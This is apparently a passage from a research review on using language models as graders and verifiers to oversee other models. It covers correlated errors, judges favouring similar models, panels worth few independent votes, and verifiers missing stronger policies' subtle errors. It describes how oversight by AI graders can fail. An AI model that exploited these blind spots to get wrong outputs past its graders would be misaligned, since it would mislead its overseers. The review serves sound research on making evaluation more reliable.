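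This version of κ, called error consistency, depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) points out two weaknesses. First, error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. This matters for grading because a grader that prefers a different wrong answer will still reject the policy's. Second, error consistency doesn't account for probabilities. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their predictions are nearly identical, but their top answers differ.

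Their replacement, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula but changes what goes into it. Observed agreement is the probability that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, that means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the results. Goel and colleagues then average over all questions. For expected agreement, let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and let every question have m options:

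expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The first term is the chance that two unrelated models both pick the right option. The second is the chance that both pick the same wrong one, assuming errors spread evenly over the wrong options.

### How a more accurate grader can discriminate worse

Suppose a policy answers 90% of four-option questions correctly. The grader solves each question itself and accepts the policy's answer if the two answers match.

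Grader A is 70% accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the policy's, so it accepts 70% of the policy's right answers. When the policy is wrong, grader A is also wrong 30% of the time. It picks the same wrong option as the policy in a third of those cases, so it accepts 10% of the policy's wrong answers.

Grader B is 90% accurate, but it errs on 80% of the questions that the policy gets wrong, and in three quarters of those cases it gives the same wrong answer as the policy. It therefore accepts 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the policy's wrong answers. Most of its errors fall on questions that the policy also gets wrong, so it accepts about 98% of the policy's right answers.

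| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 70% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 72% | 92% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| κ with the policy's answers | 0 | 0.68 |

Of 1,000 answers from the policy, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Grader B accepts nearly all of the right answers, so it gives far more correct verdicts than grader A. But it also passes 60 of the wrong answers, while grader A passes only 10.

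The overlap has to be large to have this effect. If grader B's errors were unrelated to the policy's, its AUC would be 0.93. If the two still gave the same wrong answer in three quarters of the cases where both erred, grader B would stay ahead of grader A until it also erred on about 45% of the questions the policy got wrong, compared with 10% by chance. The matching rule is also a simplification, because a grader that reads the policy's reasoning may notice a mistake that it would have made itself.

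### Higher grades for similar models

Goel and colleagues tested whether graders favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. They used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. These questions can also be answered without the options, and 39 models answered them in both forms. From the multiple-choice answers, the researchers calculated each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

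All nine graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble accurate graders. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation with the graded models' accuracy held constant:

| Grader | Correlation between similarity and score |
|---|---|
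| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.65 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.65 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 |

The effect can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's as correct, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

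However, larger graders' scores depended less on similarity in the Qwen and Llama families, and about the same in Gemma. Larger graders' scores also followed accuracy more closely. With similarity held constant, a model that was 10 points more accurate scored about 5 points higher with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader and 10 points higher with Qwen2.5-72B. So similarity distorts grades, but this experiment gives no sign that it distorts them more when the grader is more capable. The experiment also measured only average scores, which can't show whether the extra marks for similarity went to wrong answers.

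### Do shared errors increase with capability?

In a separate analysis, Goel and colleagues used published results for 130 models on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both tests, and in every subject of MMLU-Pro. Another measure, which compares the models' probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

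The rise was steeper among post-trained models than among base models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. Post-training also raised CAPA in a small comparison of architectures. Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are both transformers, the usual design for language models, and CAPA between them rose from 0.04 before post-training to 0.17 after it. CAPA between Llama and a version of Falcon built on a different design, Mamba, was lower but also rose about fourfold, from 0.017 to 0.067.

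*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure. It takes the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counts how often their answers matched. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, the answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

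More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for whether the models had the same developer. On Helm, their regression implies that two models one standard deviation above average in accuracy match about 13 points more often than two average models, while having the same developer adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face, the effects are closer, at about 5 points for accuracy and 7 for having the same developer. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, but that much agreement suggests there is one. A developer choosing graders by company name would have missed it.

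Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model from each developer as a grader, which accepted an answer only if it matched its own. Every grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer, because it gave credit for errors they shared. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong. The mechanism is the same as in the two-grader example, although Kim and colleagues report the effect on average grades, not AUC.

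### Learning from a model with different errors

Shared errors also affect how much one model can learn from another's labels. In weak-to-strong training, a developer fine-tunes a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, and the stronger model often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. Goel and colleagues repeated this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the stronger models had 7 to 9 billion.

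The students gained most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 with the accuracy gap between the two models held constant. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. The supervisors started ahead because they had already been fine-tuned on the tasks.

To test the explanation that weak labels merely draw out what the student already knows, Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on the true labels. The students trained on weak labels correctly answered 42.2% of the test questions that this copy got wrong and the weak supervisor got right, but only about 12% of those that both got wrong. So they had learned something from the supervisors that training on the true labels had not brought out. Goel and colleagues note that all their results on similarity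 are correlations. To show that similarity causes these effects, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

### Newer graders with rubrics

These multiple-choice results come from models released by early 2025. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested five newer graders on work closer to everyday grading. The graders applied rubrics to essays, chat replies and dialogues that people had already marked. Three of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, were inexpensive language models. The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted mark and write no text.

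Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether the two very different designs fail on the same outputs. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of human marks, 84 per model, and checked the three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave the same wrong mark as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the same wrong mark as the Decider in 218 of 252 (86.5%).

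Graders would repeat some of the same mistakes even if their errors were independent, for instance because all of them are severe. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated how often this would happen from how often each language model gave the same wrong mark to other outputs with the same criterion and the same human mark. By that estimate, independent errors would have matched Jev's errors 50.3% of the time and the Decider's 47.9% of the time.

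More capable graders repeated nearly as many errors. With each developer's higher-priced model, the figures were 94.8% for Jev and 79.8% for the Decider. With the original three models at high reasoning effort, Jev's figure was 97.2%. Two of the higher-priced models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced, so the results compare price tiers more than model generations.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. In the sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that Jev confidently got wrong. On one set of learners' essays, 36.3% of the human marks were at level 4 or 5, while Jev and the language models each gave those levels at most 4.2% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the rubrics left out. If so, every grader would make the same mistake because it lacked the same information, and a better rubric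 might help more than a different model. Training data could also contribute to the shared errors, since a model from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna labelled some of the Decider's training examples.

### Voting

If graders' errors were independent, a developer could remove most of them by taking a majority vote. Yang and colleagues had each grader judge the same pair of responses several times and estimated the correlation ρ between the errors in its votes. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 graders and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax graders.

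With correlations this high, extra votes barely improve accuracy. If a grader is 70% accurate, taking the majority of three independent votes would raise accuracy to 78.4%, but under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use, three votes with ρ = 0.70 raise it only to 70.4%. The model's accuracy predictions for their LLMBar juries had a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when votes were assumed to be independent.

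The most striking figures, from Qwen3-1.7B, are weaker evidence of correlated errors than the good fit across all the juries. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. But because this grader is wrong more often than right, independent votes would have lowered its score, to about 43% with five.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of different models: nine from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli converted the average correlation φ between the errors of k graders into an equivalent number of independent votes:

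effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine graders and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. When Kohli asked for step-by-step reasoning, the correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel was equivalent to 1.94 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the models chose between two responses, it was equivalent to 1.99.

A unanimous verdict from the nine models was much weaker evidence than it seemed. They agreed on 319 of the sentence pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent voters with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

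### Shared difficulty

Two models can share errors simply because some questions are hard. Suppose both models answer the easier 80% of a four-option test perfectly and get half of the rest right, with independent errors. Each is 90% accurate, and both are wrong on 5% of questions, five times the 1% expected by chance. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, κ is 0.29.

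But this kind of overlap does little harm to grading. If one of these models graded the other by matching answers, it would accept only 17% of wrong answers and have an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.93 if their errors were unrelated. The serious harm occurs when the models also choose the same wrong answer, which difficulty alone doesn't explain.

Difficulty also seems to account for only part of the overlap. Goel and colleagues found that CAPA was about the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight rise on the hardest. Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each one, then calculated what the panel would score if its errors were independent within each group. The prediction was about 94%, but the panel scored 72.0%. Difficulty explained 6.8% of this gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty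 for models, so the true share could be larger.

### Mislabelled questions

If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on a question, two models that give the true answer will appear to share an error. These false errors make up a larger share of all apparent errors as models improve, so models can appear to share more of their mistakes even if they don't. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of questions and both models answer those questions correctly. If each model scores 60%, those questions are 3 of every 40 of its apparent errors. If each scores 95%, they are 3 of every 5.

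Mislabelled questions are a serious problem for the trends that Goel and Kim found. Such questions would look very hard, because good models would appear to get them wrong, so even the slight rise in CAPA on the hardest questions could come from bad labels.

However, bad labels can't explain all shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on pairs of contradictory claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error even if the answer key is wrong. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions made up 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models jointly accepted. The check cannot detect the remaining cases, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their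 answers are consistent.

Kohli's annotations are also hard to dismiss as careless. The panel of nine was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80 of the 100 annotators agreed.

### Multiple-choice formats

When a question has three wrong options, two models that both answer incorrectly will often choose the same one by chance. They may also match because one wrong option is especially tempting. κ and the chance rates in Kim's study account for chance matches but not for tempting options. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for tempting options by estimating, for each question, how often other models' wrong answers matched. After this adjustment, some pairs among their 38 models still shared more wrong answers than others. Pairs that wrote more similar responses to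 unrelated chat prompts tended to share more wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the average correlation was modest, at about 0.22.

Models can all fail on the same question even when it has no answer options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave models the same graduate-level science questions with and without options. At least one model got each multiple-choice question right, but all of them failed on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%) in free-response form. With dozens of models and four options, at least one will usually guess right, so the multiple-choice format had hidden shared failures. But a shared failure in free response is less dangerous for grading if the models give different wrong answers, because the grader will then reject the policy's answer.

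Numerical estimates also show whether a model's error is too high or too low. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models estimated unknown quantities, and their errors on the same questions had an average correlation of 0.83. Measures less affected by extreme values gave 0.64 to 0.67. Errors weren't clearly more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

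Results from forecasting are similar, but they are weaker evidence that models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Part of any forecasting error depends on how the event turned out, which is the same for every forecaster. If three forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even though they shared no particular mistake.

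### Convergence on the truth

Better models agree more because they are right more often, and this kind of agreement is harmless. κ corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and Kim and colleagues exclude right answers.

A subtler form of the objection, which is harder to answer, is that models may share more of their errors because they have moved closer to the truth. As they learn more, they may rule out the sillier options and be left with the one that is nearly right. Two models that pick at random among three wrong options match a third of the time, but if both rule out the same option, they match half the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish near misses from bad mistakes. In this case a grader will still accept a larger share of the policy's remaining wrong answers, although there will be fewer of them and they may matter less.

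There is strong evidence, including from recent models and from questions without answer options, that models from different developers share many errors. The evidence that more capable models share more errors is weaker. It comes mainly from two multiple-choice studies of older models, where bad labels and near misses could account for some of the increase. Among the 2026 graders with rubrics, the higher-priced models repeated slightly fewer errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) also found that a group of weaker models deviated from what was wanted on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but that the best models largely avoided those failures. On the five questions that separated the models most, the best models had deviations below 30% and the weaker group above 80%.

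### Panels of different models

Combining graders from different developers reduces their shared errors only slightly. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's value fell to 1.93 votes.

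The panel also had trouble beating its best member:

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing a response (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Without labelled data, a developer can't know which model is best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy hardly helped. People's errors were less alike than the models' errors. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators, treated as interchangeable, were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the first three tasks.

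Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that explains why variety helps so little. Suppose two graders accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two graders each accept 10% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Reducing ρ to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but replacing one grader with one that accepts only 5% of false claims lowers it to 2.9%. A more accurate grader can therefore reduce shared errors more than a more independent one.

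Those two correlations are averages within and between model families, which Gorbett and colleagues measured using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, pairing across families also lowered the correlation but raised joint acceptance from 8.4% to 8.9%.

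Chen's results also suggest that accuracy matters more than variety. On a hard test, majority votes among three models were on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen used models of similar accuracy, votes among three different models beat votes among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points. Voting cannot help on a question that every model gets wrong, and all 67 models in Chen's largest pool, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models predicted fewer than half as many shared failures. Some of the 17 problems could have faulty answer keys.

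A developer can also let a cheap grader decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to another grader. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this with Jev as the first grader and the inexpensive language models as the second. It saved money but was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single grader, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Jev's confident errors never reach the second grader, which would have repeated most of them anyway.

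Choosing a panel of models by how they behave seems to work better than choosing by developer. Tieman and Markou measured how well two models' responses to the same chat prompts compress together, after allowing for length and the characters used. Responses with similar structure compress better together than apart. They then picked panels of five models whose responses were least alike. Under majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than random panels of similar capability, and slightly more right ones. The method needs no labelled data, but they tested it on models answering benchmark questions, so it is still unknown whether it would make a panel of graders better at rejecting a policy's wrong answers.

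## Can graders keep up with stronger policies?

Even a well-chosen panel can go out of date, because the policy it grades keeps improving. Better policies make fewer mistakes, and obvious mistakes, such as a wrong sum or an answer that contradicts itself, tend to disappear first, so the ones that remain are harder to spot.

Suppose a policy makes 300 blatant errors and 100 subtle ones in 1,000 answers, and its grader catches 90% of the blatant errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The grader catches 290 of the 400 wrong answers, or 72.5%. A better policy makes 50 blatant errors and 80 subtle ones, and the same grader catches 61 of those 130, or 47%. The grader's false acceptance rate has nearly doubled, from 27.5% to 53%. But it accepts fewer wrong answers, 69 instead of 110, so a user of the accepted answers is still better off.

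Comparative graders may have a similar problem. If a better policy's answers to the same question are closer in quality, the grader has smaller differences to detect. Landesberg's GPT-5 grader was much less accurate on close pairs than on distant ones.

### Stronger policies, subtler errors

Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model acted as both a policy and a verifier. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, from school arithmetic to olympiad questions, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions, and 901 questions that required reasoning about a text or a science problem. Each policy answered each problem 64 times, and every verifier judged a sample of eight of the 64 answers, half of them correct where possible, without seeing a reference answer.

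Stronger policies tend to fail on harder problems, so Zhou and colleagues measured error detection only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, using one wrong answer from each policy per problem.

The verifiers accepted most right answers whichever policy wrote them, usually at rates above 70% and approaching 100% for the strongest policies. But the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers as the policies improved. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and only 17% of Qwen3-32B's. If it accepted every right answer, its AUC would be 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and about 0.59 on Qwen3-32B's.

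Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, so shared errors could explain some of that drop. But the pattern held in all three domains and for nearly all the verifiers. It also held for a Qwen3 verifier with 235 billion parameters, for other prompts (including one with an instruction to solve the problem first), and for two Qwen3 verifiers that reasoned at length.

In the cases Zhou and colleagues read, strong policies would overlook something early and then reason consistently from the mistake, while weak policies were more likely to contradict themselves. To check this on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or mathematical facts, and missing final answers. The share of wrong answers with these surface errors fell as the policies improved.

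This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the experiment didn't vary surface errors while keeping everything else the same. Faulty answer keys could also exaggerate the decline, just as they can exaggerate shared errors.

### Where a stronger verifier helped

Across all problems, models that solved more of them were also better verifiers. But the benefit depended on a problem's difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues measured by the 15 models' average success rate on it.

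- On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, verifiers that solved more problems graded more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, grading accuracy levelled off. Among problems that the models solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7.
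- On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their balanced accuracy differed by about 0.1. Being able to solve a problem didn't ensure that a verifier would notice a subtle error in someone else's solution.

Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the policy's, which is risky when the problem is hard. In 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake. Some verifiers did worse than guessing on hard reasoning questions with three or four options, probably because they rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones that matched their own.

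Zhou and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improved when they discarded answers that a verifier rejected. The gain was largest for fairly weak policies. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma-2-9B trailed Gemma-2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering with GPT-4o and by 2.5 points after. With strong policies, the gain never exceeded about 10 points, and GPT-4o was little better than Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier. A more capable verifier therefore helped least when the policy was strongest. But no verifier solved more than about 60% of the hard mathematics problems, so the experiment can't show how well a current frontier model would grade answers to them.

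### Retraining graders on current answers

Zhou's verifiers were general-purpose models, while Singh and colleagues studied models fine-tuned for grading. They tested whether new training data lets these graders keep up with stronger policies. Their weak policies solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style problems on the first attempt, and their strong policies solved 42% to 50%.

They trained three models as graders in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples of correct judgements, direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of a correct and an incorrect judgement, and the third method combines the two. All figures below are percentage points of accuracy on questions the graders had not seen in training. The last column compares a retrained grader's accuracy on strong answers with the old grader's accuracy on weak ones.

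| Grader and training | Old grader's change on strong answers | Gain from retraining | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | +0.8 |
| Ministral 8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| Ministral 8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +2.7 |
| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +4.1 |
| Mistral 24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | +0.2 |
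| Mistral 24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | +1.2 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −0.3 |

Every old grader did worse on strong answers, and retraining always helped. In six of the nine cases, retraining more than made up for the drop. In eight of the nine, the retrained graders were more accurate on strong answers than on weak ones. If strong answers were simply harder to grade, the retrained graders should have been less accurate on them. So at least part of the old graders' drop must come from being trained on one kind of answer and tested on another.

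Graders lost less in the reverse test. On weak answers, graders trained on strong answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than graders trained on weak answers. A developer who replaces an old grader with one trained on stronger answers therefore loses little when grading older policies.

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, using only DPO, in which a grader trained on weak answers gets further training on strong ones. On strong answers, the updated Ministral grader matched one trained on strong answers from the start, while the Mistral grader came within 0.7 points and the Llama grader within 3.3. On weak answers, all three stayed within 1.7 points of the original graders.

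New questions often reduced accuracy more than new answers did. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions than on training questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. Developers tend to need harder questions as policies improve, so a grader in use will often face new questions and new answers together.

Retraining also needs correct labels. Singh's questions had known answers, but for research proposals or long proofs, someone has to judge the new policy's outputs before a grader can learn from them.

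### The knowledge ceiling

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that a grader can tell systems apart only on points that its own knowledge covers. Suppose a complete answer to a medical question makes 12 points, and the grader knows eight of them. It can rank answers that make three, five or seven of those eight, but it gives full marks both to an answer with all eight and to one with all 12. The best policies would then look equal even if one is much better. Dietz calls this the knowledge ceiling and says it doesn't depend on any relationship between the grader and the policy.

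Dietz focuses mainly on systems that search for documents and write answers from them. Many of these now use a grader internally, for instance to rank documents or filter training data. Dietz accepts that this produces real improvements by human standards. But it also moves the systems towards whatever graders score highly, so evidence that a grader's scores matched human judgements of older systems may not apply to newer ones. Prompt changes and panels offer little protection, because developers can build those into their systems too. Dietz recommends collecting fresh human judgements of current systems in every round of evaluation.

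Dietz gives no experimental evidence for the ceiling, but proposes testing whether a grader can still separate good systems from the best ones after developers have used graders to improve those systems. The ceiling is less rigid than the medical example suggests, because a grader may be able to confirm an unfamiliar point by reasoning, and a reference or source document can supply knowledge the grader lacks.

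### How many labels a grader can replace

Fresh human judgements are expensive, so developers would like to collect a few and use a grader for the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) calculated how much this can save when estimating a policy's average score, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*.

Without correction, a grader can rank a better policy below a worse one. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks policies by whether they agree with it. Policies A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets five more right and B gets 15 more. A agrees with the grader on 95 questions and B on 85, so B gets the lower mark. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always occurs on two-option questions if every policy correctly answers all the questions the grader does.

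Expert labels can correct such a bias. Suppose a grader passes 84% of 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200 answers, chosen at random, and find that 80% are right, but the grader passes 85% of those 200. Its pass rate is 5 points too high on the labelled answers, so the corrected estimate of the policy's accuracy is 84 − 5 = 79%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is unbiased however poor the grader is, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many samples.

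A poor grader still makes each estimate less precise. Let ρ be the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true labels. With the best weighting of verdicts and labels, n labels are worth at most

n/(1 − ρ²)

labels without a grader, however many verdicts the grader supplies. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same information. They then prove that ρ² is at most ½ if the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the policy's answers are. The grader can therefore save at most half of the labels.

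Suppose a policy gets 90 of 100 answers right and a grader misjudges 10 of the 100, so the grader makes as many mistakes as the policy. At best, the grader catches all 10 of the policy's errors and wrongly rejects 10 correct answers, so only half of its 20 rejections are right. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 200 labels are worth at most 360. If the grader instead misses five errors and wrongly rejects five correct answers, 200 labels are worth at most about 250. A grader that accepts everything also makes only 10 mistakes, but it saves no labels.

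The bound is compatible with good discrimination between answers. The grader that catches all 10 errors also accepts 80 of the 90 right answers, for an AUC of 0.94. It would be very useful for choosing between two answers, but less useful for estimating the policy's score, because errors are rare and 10 false alarms are enough to double their apparent number.

The proof covers right-or-wrong scores and answers that developers choose at random for labelling. It also requires an estimate that is unbiased for any policy, without assuming anything about how the grader's mistakes vary between policies. If the grader reports probabilities instead of verdicts, the same limit still applies to prediction-powered inference. Selecting answers to label strategically, rather than at random, can help, but in the paper's tests it rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

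In experiments on MMLU and the chat benchmark MT-Bench, the saving was usually less than half, even when GPT-4 graded the weaker Llama 3 70B. It was more than half when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and slightly more than half when Llama 3.1 405B graded Llama 3 70B using probabilities.

### Correcting grades when discrimination is weak

Another way to correct grades is to estimate the grader's error rates. If a grader accepts a share T of right answers and F of wrong ones, and b is the share of the policy's answers that are right, then

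pass rate = F + (T − F)b

so b = (pass rate − F)/(T − F). Suppose the pass rate is 88%, T is 0.95 and F is 0.60. The policy's true score is then 80%. But if F is really 0.70, the score is only 72%. When T − F is small, even a modest mistake in F has a large effect on the result. Strong policies also make F harder to estimate. If a policy is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 labelled answers will contain only about 20 wrong ones.

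*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by estimating all three quantities together and limiting the two error rates to ranges that fit the labelled answers. The resulting estimate may be biased, but it has less random error. The method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods. Estimating the error rates separately for answers the grader was more and less confident about gave a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

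If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, reducing it by 30% has the same effect as adding about 43% more labels. That is useful, but developers still need about 70% as many labels as before to reach the same error.

### When checking is easier than solving

Dorner's limit assumes that the grader is wrong at least as often as the policy. If checking an answer is much easier than producing one, even a weaker model might make fewer mistakes as a grader than the policy makes, and the limit would not apply. Dorner and colleagues show that a grader that makes half as many mistakes as the policy can cut the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four, and one that makes a tenth as many can cut it by up to a factor of 20. How far a grader can exceed the limit therefore depends on how much easier checking is.

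In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this with the generation-verification gap. They sampled 128 answers per question and calculated how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers the grader rated highly. They used models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, before any post-training. When the grader and the policy were different models, the gap grew with the grader's pretraining compute and shrank with the policy's. This agrees with Zhou's finding that stronger policies' errors are harder to detect.

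When each model graded itself, both sides improved together. Song and colleagues divided the gap by the distance between the policy's accuracy and 100%. With some grading methods, this relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute on mathematics. That seems to show graders more than keeping up, but the relative gap depends on the policy's accuracy as well as the grader's discrimination. For a grader that accepts or rejects answers to one question, it equals

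b(T − F)/(bT + (1 − b)F)

If T is 1 and F is 0.5, the relative gap is 17% for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 44% for one that is right 80% of the time. If F rose to 0.7 for the better policy, its relative gap would still be 26%, so the relative gap can grow while discrimination falls. The plain gap showed no comparable trend. These results are good evidence that larger models can improve their answers by grading them, but weak evidence that their discrimination keeps pace.

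A task that is easy to check in principle can still be hard for a particular model to check. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models gained much from checking their own work. Filtering its own answers this way raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that in pretraining, smaller models had seen plenty of mathematics being checked but little Sudoku.

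When Song and colleagues trained models on answers that the models themselves had approved, the gap fell to nearly zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. The researchers suspect that, for some questions, the models failed to recognise rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

For facts, Song and colleagues expected no gap between answering and checking, because a model that doesn't know an answer shouldn't be able to check it either. On trivia questions, Qwen2 models gained less than one percentage point by filtering their own answers. But *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap. It tested eight open models throughout their training on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it,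 and when they were then trained on unrelated material, they kept the ability to recognise facts better than the ability to state them.

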